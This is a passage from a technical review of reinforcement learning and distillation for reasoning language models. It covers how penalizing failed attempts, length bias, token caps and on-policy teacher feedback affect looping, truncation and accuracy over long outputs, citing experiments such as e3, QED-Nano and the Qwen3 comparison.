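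The negative gradient does not seem to be enough by itself, though. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three models, including the loop-prone R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Training that model on successes alone or failures alone damaged its reasoning, while training on both improved it steadily. Qwen3-8B-Base eventually produced garbled characters when trained only on failures. A penalty lowers the probability of whatever the model wrote, but without successes, the training doesn't specify which outputs should become more likely.

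Tang and colleagues also found that training on successes shortened the outputs and training on failures lengthened them. Some of the growth in length that people attribute to better reasoning may come from a detail of GRPO. The original version averages the update over the tokens of each rollout, so each token in a failed 30,000-token rollout gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a failed 3,000-token one. The model can therefore reduce the penalty per token by making its wrong answers longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* removed the division by length. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way still wrote more as its reward rose, but its outputs grew less and its wrong answers became substantially shorter.

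*RL in Name Only?* (2025) observed longer outputs after training on wrong answers and attributes them to the same division. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), however, compared accuracy after training on successes and failures, and reports the same results without the bias. The bias probably explains part of the extra length, especially in wrong answers, but not the main effects of the negative gradient.

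### Checking is easier than solving

Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *e3* that a model benefits from writing more if it is better at checking answers than at producing them. They call this difference the verification-generation gap. Such a model can propose an answer, reject it and try again within one trace. The name *e3* is short for "exploration enables extrapolation", where extrapolation means that accuracy keeps improving beyond the training cap.

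They tested this on two tasks with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. In Countdown, the model combines a few given numbers in an equation to reach a target number. Finding the equation takes a search, but checking it takes only a little arithmetic. In the other task, the model multiplies two five-digit numbers. Checking a product is about as hard as calculating it, and the model rarely tried to check.

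On Countdown, accuracy and response length both rose as the researchers raised the training cap from 512 to 2,048 tokens. Models trained with caps of about 500 to 1,000 tokens kept improving at test budgets 8 to 16 times as large. On multiplication, giving the trained model 16 times as many tokens raised its accuracy by at most two percentage points.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on correct multiplication traces from stronger models, which checked their intermediate steps. After that, RL produced longer responses, and the model did extrapolate. The traces may have taught it more than checking, so the experiment doesn't prove that the gap alone made the difference. It does show that RL could build on a skill the model had learned by imitation, although RL had not developed that skill by itself in the original run.

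### Removing the negative gradient

The most direct evidence about loops comes from another experiment by Setlur and colleagues, which compared ordinary GRPO with a version that set the update from every failed rollout to zero. The altered version still trained on the model's own text and selected for correct results, so the comparison isolates the effect of penalizing failures. Both versions weighted tokens equally regardless of rollout length, so the length bias can't explain the difference.

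Without the negative gradient, the entropy of the next token collapsed. Given more tokens than in training, the version trained without it ended more of its responses to mathematics problems in a repeating stream of tokens. On Countdown, it tried fewer distinct equations over the course of training, and the number of attempts per response stopped growing. It was also less accurate. On mathematics problems so hard that QwQ-32B had failed all 32 attempts, doubling the test budget widened the gap between the two versions.

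This suggests that training a model on its own text is not what prevents the repetition, or is only part of what does. The method of Zhao and colleagues also discarded failures, and it produced short, accurate answers. The results are compatible because that method aimed for brevity, while Setlur and colleagues observed the repetition when models ran past the length they were trained at. A model can look stable at its training length and still have few useful ways to continue beyond it.

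Setlur and colleagues attribute the longer responses to changes in the probability of the end marker. When a model stops with a wrong answer, the negative gradient makes the marker less likely at that point, and some of its probability goes to continuations such as "Wait". If the model is good at checking, continuing often leads to a correct answer, which the positive part of the update then reinforces. In the multiplication task without the preparatory fine-tuning, the negative gradient hardly changed the number of checks.

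A rollout that hits the length limit has no end marker to penalize, so the update makes the text that kept it going less likely. The negative gradient therefore makes a model more likely to continue after a short wrong answer and less likely to ramble until it reaches the limit. The balance between these effects depends on which failure is more common.

### Better guesses or more of them

Setlur and colleagues use a simple model to explain why longer traces can help. Suppose a language model makes up to $k$ independent guesses in one trace, each wrong with probability $p$, and stops as soon as it finds the right answer. If it checks every guess correctly, it fails only when all $k$ guesses are wrong, which happens with probability $p^k$.

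With $p = 0.8$, the model fails 51% of the time with three guesses and 11% of the time with ten. To match the ten-guess result with three guesses, it would have to cut $p$ to about 0.47. Learning to make more guesses may be much easier than learning to guess that much better. The researchers think SFT on fixed traces mainly lowers $p$, while the negative gradient also increases $k$.

The calculation depends heavily on perfect checking. The next table extends it to a model that always accepts a right answer but sometimes accepts a wrong one.

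| Wrong guesses the model accepts | Failure with 3 guesses | With 10 guesses | With unlimited guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 51% | 11% | 0% |
| 10% | 55% | 31% | 29% |
| 50% | 69% | 67% | 67% |

A model that accepts half of its wrong guesses gains almost nothing from guessing more than three times. It matters just as much that the guesses are independent. The student that made the same mistake with the rule for 11 on every attempt was effectively making one guess many times. RL reduced this problem at least on Countdown, where the trained model was less likely to repeat the equation it had just tried.

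Setlur and colleagues also simulated the learning process. At each step, a small program chose one of 100 actions or stopped, and it earned a reward only if it found the one correct action. At first, it was likely to stop early and very unlikely to pick the correct action. With GRPO, the average length rose from 15 to 45 steps as stopping became less likely. Once the program had found the correct action often enough, it learned to choose it quickly, and the length fell again. When the researchers removed the negative gradient, neither length nor reward improved. They did not see attempts shorten later in real language models, where a direct route to the answer is much harder to find.

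### The e3 recipe and its limits

For the full recipe, Setlur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B first on easy mathematics problems with a cap of 8,000 tokens, then on medium and hard problems with a cap of 16,000. In trial runs on easy problems, a cap of 4,000 taught the model to stop too early. A cap of 16,000 made learning so noisy that, when tested at 16,000 tokens, the model did worse than one trained with a cap of 8,000.

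As a rule of thumb, they therefore set the cap for each stage to the smallest one at which doubling the budget would improve the current model's accuracy by no more than a fifth. Most attempts then fit within the cap, but longer ones can still improve accuracy.

With a test budget of 32,000 tokens, twice the final training cap, the model solved 43.8% of the 2025 AIME, compared with 35.5% for Qwen3-1.7B. Its accuracy kept rising between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, and it rose more than when the researchers appended "Wait" to make the model continue. On a harder contest, HMMT 2025, accuracy rose from 22.2% to 24.7%.

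The 32,000-token length exceeded the cap in this RL training, but the model had probably seen sequences that long before. Setlur and colleagues note that Qwen3's developers used outputs of about 32,000 tokens in post-training. The recipe may have restored or improved an ability to use that length instead of creating one.

RL does not reliably produce extrapolation either. When the researchers tested other open models on the 2025 AIME, most gained little between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, and the small models with RL extrapolated no better than R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was trained only by imitation. The researchers suspect that the traces used to train R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B varied enough in length that it did not learn to stop at a particular point.

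Setlur and colleagues name the starting model's tendency to repeat earlier text as the main obstacle to training with still longer outputs. The negative gradient reduced repeated endings compared with the altered version, but it did not remove this tendency. The training was also not purely on-policy, because they deliberately reused slightly outdated rollouts to keep entropy up.

In a blog post, Setlur and Kumar use these results to address a wider dispute over whether RL teaches models anything new. They accept that RL with low token caps, narrow data and simple right-or-wrong rewards mostly "sharpens" a model, making it more likely to give answers it could already find. *DeepSeekMath*, with a cap of 1,024 tokens, fits this description, since its RL made the most common answer correct more often but did not increase the chance that at least one of many attempts was right. Setlur and Kumar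 argue that RL can go further if it rewards long chains of guessing and checking. In *e3*, the share of AIME problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 65.2% to 67.2%, a small gain that only weakly supports their view.

### A theorem about imitation and verification

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest theoretical case for using rewards. It compares two ways of improving a base model that may write up to $H$ tokens. A verifier-free method imitates $n$ correct traces from an expert. A verifier-based method receives $n$ of the base model's own attempts, each with a score.

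The score favors early solutions. A trace earns nothing until it reaches a correct solution and one point for every token from then on, so solving the problem at token $T$ earns $H - T + 1$ points. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theorem compares how far each method falls short of the best expert:

- Any verifier-free method can fall short by at least about $H/\sqrt{n}$ points in the worst case.
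- A particular verifier-based method falls short by at most about $H/n$ points.

If the budget and the number of traces are both 10,000, these shortfalls are 100 points and 1 point. If both are a million, the shortfalls are 1,000 points and 1 point. As long as the number of traces grows in proportion to the budget, both the ratio and the difference between the shortfalls grow as $\sqrt{H}$.

This is consistent with the imitation guarantee of Foster and colleagues, on whose work the proof builds. That guarantee applies only when the total score does not grow with length, and here the maximum total score is $H$.

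The result depends on two properties of the base model. First, its solutions must be heterogeneous, meaning that some reach the answer much sooner than others. A model trained to imitate them then has to reproduce both efficient and wasteful traces without knowing which are which. Second, the base model must have a reasonable chance of writing a trace that scores well above its own average, a condition called anti-concentration. Otherwise, training on the scores has no unusually good traces to reinforce. In tests with Llama models on MATH, roughly a quarter of the correct traces met this standard.

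The theorem also requires the expert to stay statistically close to the base model. An expert built by selecting the base model's own best answers fits this condition. DeepSeek-R1 fits it much less well when it teaches a small model, because it can write solutions that the student would almost never produce. The theorem therefore doesn't show that RL beats distillation from a far stronger model.

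It also does not show that the gap in accuracy grows. A shortfall can grow in points while shrinking as a share of the maximum, since 100 points is 1% of the maximum when the budget is 10,000 tokens, but 1,000 points is only 0.1% when the budget is a million. A model that solves every problem 100 tokens later than another also scores 100 points lower, even though both are equally accurate. Setlur and colleagues argue that at large budgets the best expert must also solve new problems, so a growing shortfall would eventually mean lower accuracy, but the points combine speed and accuracy in one score.

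Unlike GRPO, the verifier-based method in the proof learns a scoring function from a fixed set of the base model's attempts and then optimizes the model against that function. Its advantage therefore comes from the scores, not from fresh rollouts. In the experiments on real mathematics problems, the researchers did no RL because of its cost. They instead sampled several answers and used a trained verifier to select the best. This matched the performance of imitating long search traces with about an eighth of the tokens, though imitation did better on problems where the model's solutions varied little.

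### When imitation has the hardest time

Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use the same scoring to ask which problems suit each method. They define the relative budget as

$$\xi = \frac{H}{\mathbb{E}[T]},$$

the token limit divided by the average number of tokens the model needs to reach its first correct solution. For a model that needs 8,000 tokens on average, a limit of 2,000 gives $\xi = 0.25$, a limit of 8,000 gives 1, and a limit of 40,000 gives 5.

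RL is most efficient when $\xi$ is near 1, where successes and failures are both common. When $\xi$ is far below 1, almost every rollout fails, so RL has very few successes to learn from. When $\xi$ is far above 1, almost every rollout succeeds early, so each update brings little improvement.

According to the theory, imitation of successful traces also works worst near 1, where its error bound is largest. With a very small budget, the few successes are all short, and with a very large one, nearly all successes finish with most of the budget unused, so their lengths differ little relative to the budget. Near 1, the imitator has to learn from a mixture of quick, lucky successes and others that barely fit.

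Wachi and colleagues tested the RL half of this prediction by training two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, using GRPO and varying the cap. Accuracy was negligible when $\xi$ was far below 1, rose sharply near 1, and leveled off above about 1.5. They did not run the corresponding experiments with SFT, so only the theory supports the claim about imitation.

The theory suggests that if a model almost never solves a problem within the token cap, SFT can first reduce the number of tokens it needs, so that RL has successful attempts to reinforce. This would help explain why developers use SFT before RL, and why Luo and colleagues got better results from RL after a large amount of SFT.

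Wachi and colleagues assume that the average $T$ is finite, which excludes attempts that loop forever. Such an attempt never reaches a solution, so its $T$ is infinite, and if even one attempt in a hundred gets stuck this way, the average is infinite too and the relative budget is zero. Their theory therefore describes models that are slow to find the answer, but not a model caught in a locked loop, which would not find it with any budget.

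## Results before and after reinforcement learning

Several groups have measured a model before and after an RL stage, and in most cases fewer outputs hit the token limit afterwards. It is much less clear which part of RL causes the drop.

### QED-Nano

Qu and colleagues built their 4-billion-parameter prover, QED-Nano, from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a model that could already reason at length. About 95% of this model's responses ended within 50,000 tokens. SFT on proofs of at most 45,000 tokens made this fairly stable model unstable. It began producing outputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens, in which it repeated itself or wandered until it reached the token limit.

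Removing wrong proofs from the training data did not prevent overlong outputs, though it may have reduced them, which makes flawed proofs a less likely cause. The full set of 7,500 proofs included wrong ones, but the researchers also trained a version on only 4,300 correct proofs, one per problem, as described in an appendix to the paper. This version earned higher grades on IMO-ProofBench, a benchmark of olympiad proofs, and RL started from it. Its outputs were still far too long when RL began.

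Ending SFT too early is a more plausible explanation. RL started from the model after 372 SFT updates. At 32 proofs per update, as in the researchers' main run, that is slightly less than three passes over the data. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, answers were longest early in SFT and kept getting shorter over eight passes.

The appendix also compares three starting models, each fine-tuned at eight learning rates. On ProofBench, where a proof earns up to 7 points, the best average was 0.29 for the plain base model, 2.11 for the chat model and 2.85 for the reasoning model. The base model learned almost nothing from the proofs, so these traces helped only the models that already had some of the skill. Both ablations compare only grades, so they can't show what caused the excess length.

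For the RL stage, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for every problem, and a smaller model used it to grade each attempt from 0 to 7. In the basic setup, each update used 16 attempts at each of 64 problems, with a limit of 50,000 tokens per attempt. Early in RL from the fine-tuned model, often around 60% of attempts ran over the limit. At that rate, about 600 of the 1,024 attempts in a batch end without a finished proof, and one that was close to a good proof earns no more reward than one stuck in a loop. On a hard problem where 90% of attempts run over, there would be a 19% chance that all 16 did, and the model would then learn nothing from that problem.

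Qu and colleagues report that RL after SFT shortened the model's outputs, but RL applied directly to the original reasoning model lengthened them. The direction seems to depend on where the model starts. When nearly all attempts fit within the length limit, outputs can grow without exceeding it. A model that exceeds the limit on most attempts is most likely to earn reward by finishing sooner.

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
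|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| after SFT | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| after SFT and RL | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |

SFT accounts for nearly all of the gain on IMO-ProofBench and just over half of the gain on ProofBench. On IMO-AnswerBench, which checks only final answers, nearly all of the gain came during RL, even though RL trained the model on proof problems. Perhaps the fine-tuned model often failed to reach an answer, and RL mainly taught it to reach one. The paper does not report how many test outputs finished at each stage, so better reasoning could also explain this gain.

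RL also only partly fixed the problem. The final model averaged 93,690 tokens per attempt on IMO-ProofBench, nearly twice the limit of 50,000. If half of its outputs took 40,000 tokens, the other half would average about 147,000. The paper does not report this average for the model before RL, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The final version of the training also went beyond ordinary RL by splitting long attempts into segments and passing a summary from one to the next, which made the outputs shrink faster.

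### Finishing more often without solving more

*Expanding Reasoning Potential in Foundation Model by Learning Diverse Chains of Thought* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports truncation rates for three versions of one model, which has 85 billion parameters and uses about 6 billion for each token. The versions differ in the text they were trained on late in pretraining. One was trained only on general educational text (KnowEdu). For the other two, a third of the text was long reasoning traces, taken from a broad pool (LongCoTPool) for one and from a selection of that pool (CoTP) for the other. The selected traces resembled a small set that the researchers had picked for its useful reasoning patterns.

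All three versions then went through the same SFT on 60,000 long traces of up to 16,384 tokens each, followed by 300 steps of RL. Each RL attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long. The paper gives no separate limit for the tests, so the tests probably used the same one. The table shows the results on the 2025 AIME.

| Late pretraining text | Cut off after SFT | Cut off after RL | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after RL |
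|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowEdu | 82% | 45% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| LongCoTPool | 71% | 2% | 21.9% | 31.9% |
| CoTP | 62% | 6% | 28.0% | 40.8% |

After RL, the KnowEdu version finished far more of its answers, but almost none were right. Its response lengths kept fluctuating during RL, while those of the other two versions settled. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training was close to collapse.

The drop from 71% to 2% in answers cut off at the limit overstates the progress, because accuracy rose by only 10 percentage points. Assuming that cut-off answers count as wrong, roughly six of every seven additional finished answers were wrong. After RL, the CoTP version reached the limit slightly more often than the LongCoTPool version but solved considerably more problems.

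Accuracy can also rise while truncation falls only slightly. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) reports that 400 steps of RL raised a fine-tuned model's accuracy from 43.9% to 68.2%, while the share of outputs cut off at 8,192 tokens fell from 23.3% to 18.6%. *GlyphBench* (2026) reports that RL cut truncation at about 32,000 tokens from 22.6% to 6.5% and shortened the average output from 12,100 tokens to 7,700. RL on mathematics and code also reduced truncation, so the effect does not depend on one kind of training problem.

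### When the fine-tuned model has enough tokens

Raising the token limit sometimes improves accuracy as much as RL does. Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025) tested this in *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model on 525 long reasoning traces, then applied RL on 1,000 grade-school math problems from GSM8K.

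Their tests used budget forcing, which controls the length of a model's reasoning. If the model stops before it has used its budget, the software adds the word "Wait" to make it continue. If the model exceeds the budget, the software ends the reasoning and prompts the model for its answer. The researchers also ran both models without budget forcing, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K test set, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

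| Reasoning budget | SFT only | SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 32% (638) | 43% (268) |
| 4,096 tokens | 62% (4,128) | 67% (2,681) |
| No forcing, up to 32,000 tokens | 67% (5,158) | 65% (669) |

With tight budgets, the RL model was clearly better. With no forcing, the fine-tuned model did about as well, and the two-point difference on 1,319 questions could easily be chance. RL cut the answers to just over an eighth of their length but did not make the model better at the problems.

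With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the fine-tuned model left only 1.4% of its answers unfinished, even though the tests ran at temperature zero. So it was wordy but not really unstable. However, the tests used grade-school problems, which seldom need long arguments. The researchers left out the AIME and MATH-500 results because the scores were too low. A model that loops on a hard proof would probably not benefit in the same way from a higher token limit.

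Tarunokusumo and Cunha also rewarded brevity explicitly. A correct attempt earned more if it was shorter than the others, a wrong one lost a point, and an unfinished one lost a further point. Attempts were limited to only 512 tokens. The model kept hitting this limit for the first 2,000 training steps, and then its attempts settled at around 350 tokens. Because the reward favored short attempts, their length is little evidence of whether the model had become better at handling its own mistakes.

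### Confounds in before-and-after comparisons

Even a reward for correctness alone favors short answers if there is a token limit. Suppose half of a model's attempts are short and half are long, and 40% of each kind would be correct if they could finish. If the limit cuts off all the long ones, the average reward is 0.4 for short attempts and 0 for long ones. The overall mean is 0.2, so before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average advantage is +0.2 for short attempts and −0.2 for long ones. The update therefore makes long attempts less likely, even though they would have been correct just as often without the limit.

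*PAEC* (2026) describes this as an implicit selection pressure. In that paper's training run, about a tenth of the responses hit the length limit at first, but the share soon fell to a low level. Endless loops always hit the limit, so the same pressure acts on them. Less truncation may be enough for a developer who only wants finished answers, but truncation would fall even if RL did nothing to help the model recover from errors.

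In *BudgetThinker*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep to a stated token budget, with markers in the text that show how much of it is left. After RL with a budget of 6,000 tokens, 47.0% of answers stayed within a budget of 2,000. After further rounds with budgets of 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000, 86.8% did, and accuracy at that budget had risen from 79.6% to 83.6%. The model wrote its own training text in every round, so the improvement came from the smaller budgets and the additional training, not from a switch to on-policy text.

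Pressure to write shorter responses does not always work. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) reports a comparison run that imposed a hard length limit even on problems the model had already mastered. Training became unstable and entropy collapsed. Responses grew longer on average, and many contained a meaningless repeated pattern. In *SimpleOPD* (2026), truncation and repetition both rose during on-policy distillation. In both cases the model trained on its own text, so on-policy text is not enough to ensure stability.

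An RL stage also gives the model more problems to train on and uses more computation. Tarunokusumo and Cunha took their RL problems from the same collection as their test, while their SFT traces came from a different set of questions. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT can generalize as well as RL given enough data from a suitable source. Ren and colleagues found that more SFT can also shorten answers. A fair comparison therefore needs one version of the model that receives more SFT and another that receives RL. Ramos and colleagues included both, and the extra SFT barely changed the scores, but they were studying long inputs.

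### Isolating on-policy text

A controlled experiment could start from one fine-tuned model that loops and train three copies of it. All three would use the same loss, the same questions and the same number of updates. The only difference would be the source of the training text:

- the teacher
- the student as it was at the start, in one fixed set of answers
- the current student, which writes new answers before every update

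The researchers would keep only correct answers and match their lengths across the copies, so that none of the three learned to be brief. They would then count loops and unfinished answers at several temperatures, with an output limit well above the longest training text. If only the third copy stopped looping, fresh on-policy text would be the likely cause. If the second copy did equally well, training on text in the student's own style would be enough. The researchers could train further copies with a penalty for failed attempts or a length limit, to measure the effect of each.

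Zhao and colleagues (2026) came closest to this when they compared fresh answers with older ones, keeping the loss, the filter and the number of questions the same. But they had no copy of the model that learned from a teacher, and the filter's limit of 3,500 tokens removed long answers from both versions. They also measured length and accuracy, not loops. Their result shows that fresh text helps a model become concise without losing accuracy, but not whether it helps a model stay stable over 50,000 tokens.

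Other work from 2026 changes the training text but measures other effects. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) found that a model forgets less of what it knew if the SFT data resemble its own output. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) also leaves the SFT loss unchanged and uses sampling to make outside data more like the model's own text. In a complementary test, Setlur and colleagues kept the on-policy text but removed the penalty for failures, and repetition increased. No one seems to have run the full experiment yet, with loops as the outcome.

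In *Athanor*, a less controlled study, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents, each running Claude Opus 5.5, train Qwen3-4B-Base into a general assistant over 104 hours without research advice. One agent noticed that its fine-tuned model looped at temperature zero, the setting used for five of the six evaluation tasks. RL did not fix the looping. The agent's explanation was that RL trained on randomly sampled answers, which rarely looped.

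The agent then gave each training attempt a one-in-four chance of being generated at temperature zero. The next version of the model averaged 57.3, up from 49.7. The agent had also rebuilt the set of training problems, so the gain does not come from this change alone. The paper reports scores but no loop rates.

If the agent was right, RL repairs only failures that occur in training rollouts. It would therefore not repair a loop that starts at token 80,000 if every training rollout ends at 50,000. This may partly explain why QED-Nano's outputs stayed so long.

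Zhao and colleagues seem to have found the opposite about temperature. When they generated the training answers at 0.3 or 0.6 instead of 1.0, the answers became far too short and accuracy fell, in some cases collapsing. They argue that text sampled at a lower temperature is no longer truly on-policy. However, low-temperature sampling favors tokens that are already likely, and their method trains only on successes, which makes those tokens even more likely each round. The agent in *Athanor* kept three quarters of the attempts random and used GRPO, which also penalizes failures, so training discourages looping when a temperature-zero attempt gets stuck in a loop.

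The *Athanor* agents then averaged the weights of several models and fine-tuned the resulting model on its own shortest correct answers. The final model still hit the limit of 16,384 tokens on 18% of the logic puzzles and 24% of the mathematics problems. Zhou and colleagues later doubled the limit and sampled the answers at temperature 0.6, but the logic score stayed at 63%. Most of the unfinished answers were to large puzzles, which the model could rarely solve.

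## Teacher feedback on the student's own text

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own training text, as in GRPO, but a teacher model gives feedback on every token instead of a program checking whether the answer is right. The method therefore tests whether training on a model's own text is enough to keep long outputs stable without an outcome reward. It does raise accuracy, sometimes by more than RL, but several groups have also seen it turn fairly stable students into models that repeat themselves until they hit the token limit.

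Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) gave the method its general form in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. They treated distillation as imitation learning in which an expert gives feedback on the learner's own attempts, as in DAgger, and proposed it as a remedy for exposure bias. Their students had 77 to 800 million parameters and their teacher about 3 billion. On summaries, translations and arithmetic problems, the students improved roughly twice as much as with ordinary distillation. The outputs were short, so the experiments did not test stability over thousands of tokens.

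### Which contexts, and which direction

Distillation objectives compare the teacher's probabilities $\pi_T$ with the student's $\pi_\theta$. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$, which is zero if the two are identical and changes if $P$ and $Q$ swap places. Ordinary distillation minimizes the forward KL, averaged over contexts $s$ from the teacher's traces:

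$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{teacher}}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right].$$

SFT on those traces approximates this, with the token that the teacher wrote standing in for its full set of probabilities. On-policy distillation of reasoning models mostly minimizes the reverse KL, averaged over contexts from the student's own attempts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{student}}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right].$$

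The forward KL is large when the teacher assigns a high probability to a token and the student assigns it a low one. The reverse KL is large in the opposite case.

The two formulas differ in both the contexts and the direction of the KL divergence, but these can be chosen independently, as Agarwal and colleagues did. Their basic on-policy method used the forward KL on the student's text, and they also tried mixtures of student text and fixed text. The best direction depended on the task, and the reverse KL made outputs less varied.

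The direction of the KL divergence matters a good deal for a student that cannot tell which step is correct. The student in the graph task, for example, can't distinguish five paths. Suppose the teacher gives 0.66 to the correct path, 0.01 to each wrong one and 0.3 to jumping back. The forward KL is lowest when the student uses the average of the teacher's probabilities, which is 0.14 for each path and 0.3 for jumping back. The reverse KL is lowest at the geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1. The geometric mean is $0.66^{1/5}\times 0.01^{4/5}\approx 0.023$ for each path and still 0.3 for jumping back. After rescaling, each path gets about 0.06 and jumping back gets 0.72.

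Under the reverse KL, this student's best policy is to jump back most of the time. Each path is wrong in four of the five contexts and is penalized severely when wrong, while jumping back never badly mismatches the teacher. If the teacher gave each wrong path a probability of only 0.001, the student would jump back 94% of the time. This assumes that the five contexts stay equally common and that the student never learns to tell them apart, which good feedback might change. Still, a teacher's feedback can in principle make a student loop more, even when it is given on the student's own text.

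### One training step

Most of the reasoning work uses a cheap version that looks only at the tokens the student actually wrote:

1. The student writes one or more attempts at a problem.
2. The teacher reads each finished attempt and computes the probability that it would have given to every token.
3. Each token gets its own advantage, $\log(p_T/p_S)$, where $p_T$ is the teacher's probability for that token and $p_S$ is the student's.
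4. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the student writes new attempts.

Suppose that the student has just written an answer and three tokens could follow.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Advantage if the student writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| end marker | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.10 |
| "Wait" | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.51 |
| "Alternatively" | 0.1 | 0.3 | +1.10 |

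If the student writes the end marker, the marker's score falls by 0.44, and the scores of "Wait" and "Alternatively" rise by 0.33 and 0.11. If it writes "Wait", that score rises by 0.36, but the score of "Alternatively" falls by 0.05, even though the teacher gives "Alternatively" three times the probability that the student does. Over many attempts, this fall is offset because the student sometimes writes "Alternatively", which raises its score sharply, but a token that the student never writes gets no such increase.

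The feedback is much denser than in GRPO, and the student can learn from a problem even if all its attempts fail. But the usual update treats the contexts as fixed, so it doesn't penalize a token for leading into a loop a thousand tokens later. An outcome reward would penalize that token along with the others in the attempt.

### Compared with RL from the same starting point

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* contains the best-known comparison. The Qwen team took an 8-billion-parameter model that had been trained only to imitate its teachers' answers, and trained it further on mathematics and programming questions in two ways. The figures in brackets are the shares of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

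| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| imitation only | 55.0% (90.0%) | 42.8% (83.3%) | 42.0% | – |
| then RL | 67.6% (90.0%) | 55.5% (83.3%) | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| then on-policy distillation | 74.4% (93.3%) | 65.5% (86.7%) | 60.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave higher accuracy than RL with a tenth of the computation. The Qwen team also concludes that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve, while RL did not. There is little evidence for that conclusion, because each year's AIME contributes only 30 problems to this test. The rise from 90.0% to 93.3% is one problem, and so is the rise in 2025.

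For accuracy, then, a student with a good enough teacher does not need its own outcome reward. However, the teachers in the Qwen3 series learned to reason with RL, and the 1,800 hours are very unlikely to include the time spent training them. The comparison also lacks a student that only kept imitating, so the gain could come partly from more teaching rather than from on-policy text. It does not include data on loops, answer lengths or unfinished answers.

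### Feedback that worsens with length

DAgger only works if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Backtracking When It Strays* that teachers of reasoning models increasingly can't. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter student on traces from Qwen3-32B or gpt-oss-120b, then compared each model's next-token predictions in student-written and teacher-written text. The student's predictions in the two kinds of text moved further apart as the text grew longer, which fits exposure bias, but the teacher's did too. The researchers call the teacher's divergence reversed exposure bias. The student's flawed argument is unfamiliar text for the teacher too, so the teacher's feedback gets worse where the student most needs help.

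These measurements are weaker evidence than they look. Two attempts at the same problem will have reached different points after several thousand tokens, so even a perfect reader would expect different words next. Wang and colleagues also found that the teacher gave the student's tokens less probability than the student did, but on average this is true of any teacher that differs from its student. Averaged over everything the student might write, the advantage equals minus the reverse KL, so it is negative unless the two models agree exactly. In the three-token example, it is −0.40.

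*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has more direct evidence. The researchers had the teacher finish solutions that the student had begun, and counted how often it reached the right answer. The teacher's accuracy fell as the student's part got longer, and was soon close to the student's own. In a second test, they gave a student of 0.6 billion parameters feedback on only part of each response. Feedback on the first 30% of the tokens worked at least as well as feedback on all of them, but the student learned almost nothing from feedback on the last 30%.

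This makes a teacher unlikely to show the student how to escape from trouble at token 30,000, but early feedback can still help the student avoid it. When *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* gave later tokens less weight as disagreements between teacher and student accumulated, a 4-billion-parameter student learned faster, scoring 49.3% on the 2025 AIME after ten updates instead of 42.4%. By the end of training, the lead had shrunk to 1.7 points.

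Wang and colleagues instead try to keep the teacher out of contexts where its advice is poor. Their method builds training examples in three stages:

1. **Monitor.** The student writes a solution step by step. The teacher scores each step by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the step's tokens. The step passes if its score is at least $\gamma_0 e^{-\alpha H}$, where $H$ measures how uncertain the teacher is about what comes next and $\gamma_0$ and $\alpha$ are fixed settings. The student therefore gets more freedom where several continuations are reasonable.
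2. **Backtrack.** When a step fails, the method looks for the earlier point where the score dropped most sharply after a step that had passed. The teacher writes its own continuation from just before that drop.
3. **Stitch.** The training example consists of the student's text up to and including the failed step, a word such as "However", and the teacher's continuation. The student then learns from these examples through ordinary SFT.

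Suppose that four steps score 0.8, 0.7, 0.35 and 0.15, and the threshold is 0.2 throughout. Only the fourth step falls below the threshold, but the sharpest drop is at the third, so the teacher continues from the end of the second. The training example then contains the student's four steps, the word "However", and the teacher's better third step. Because the teacher wrote that step without the mistake in its context, the example includes no explanation of what went wrong. Training on it can teach the student to abandon a failing argument, but probably not to diagnose one.

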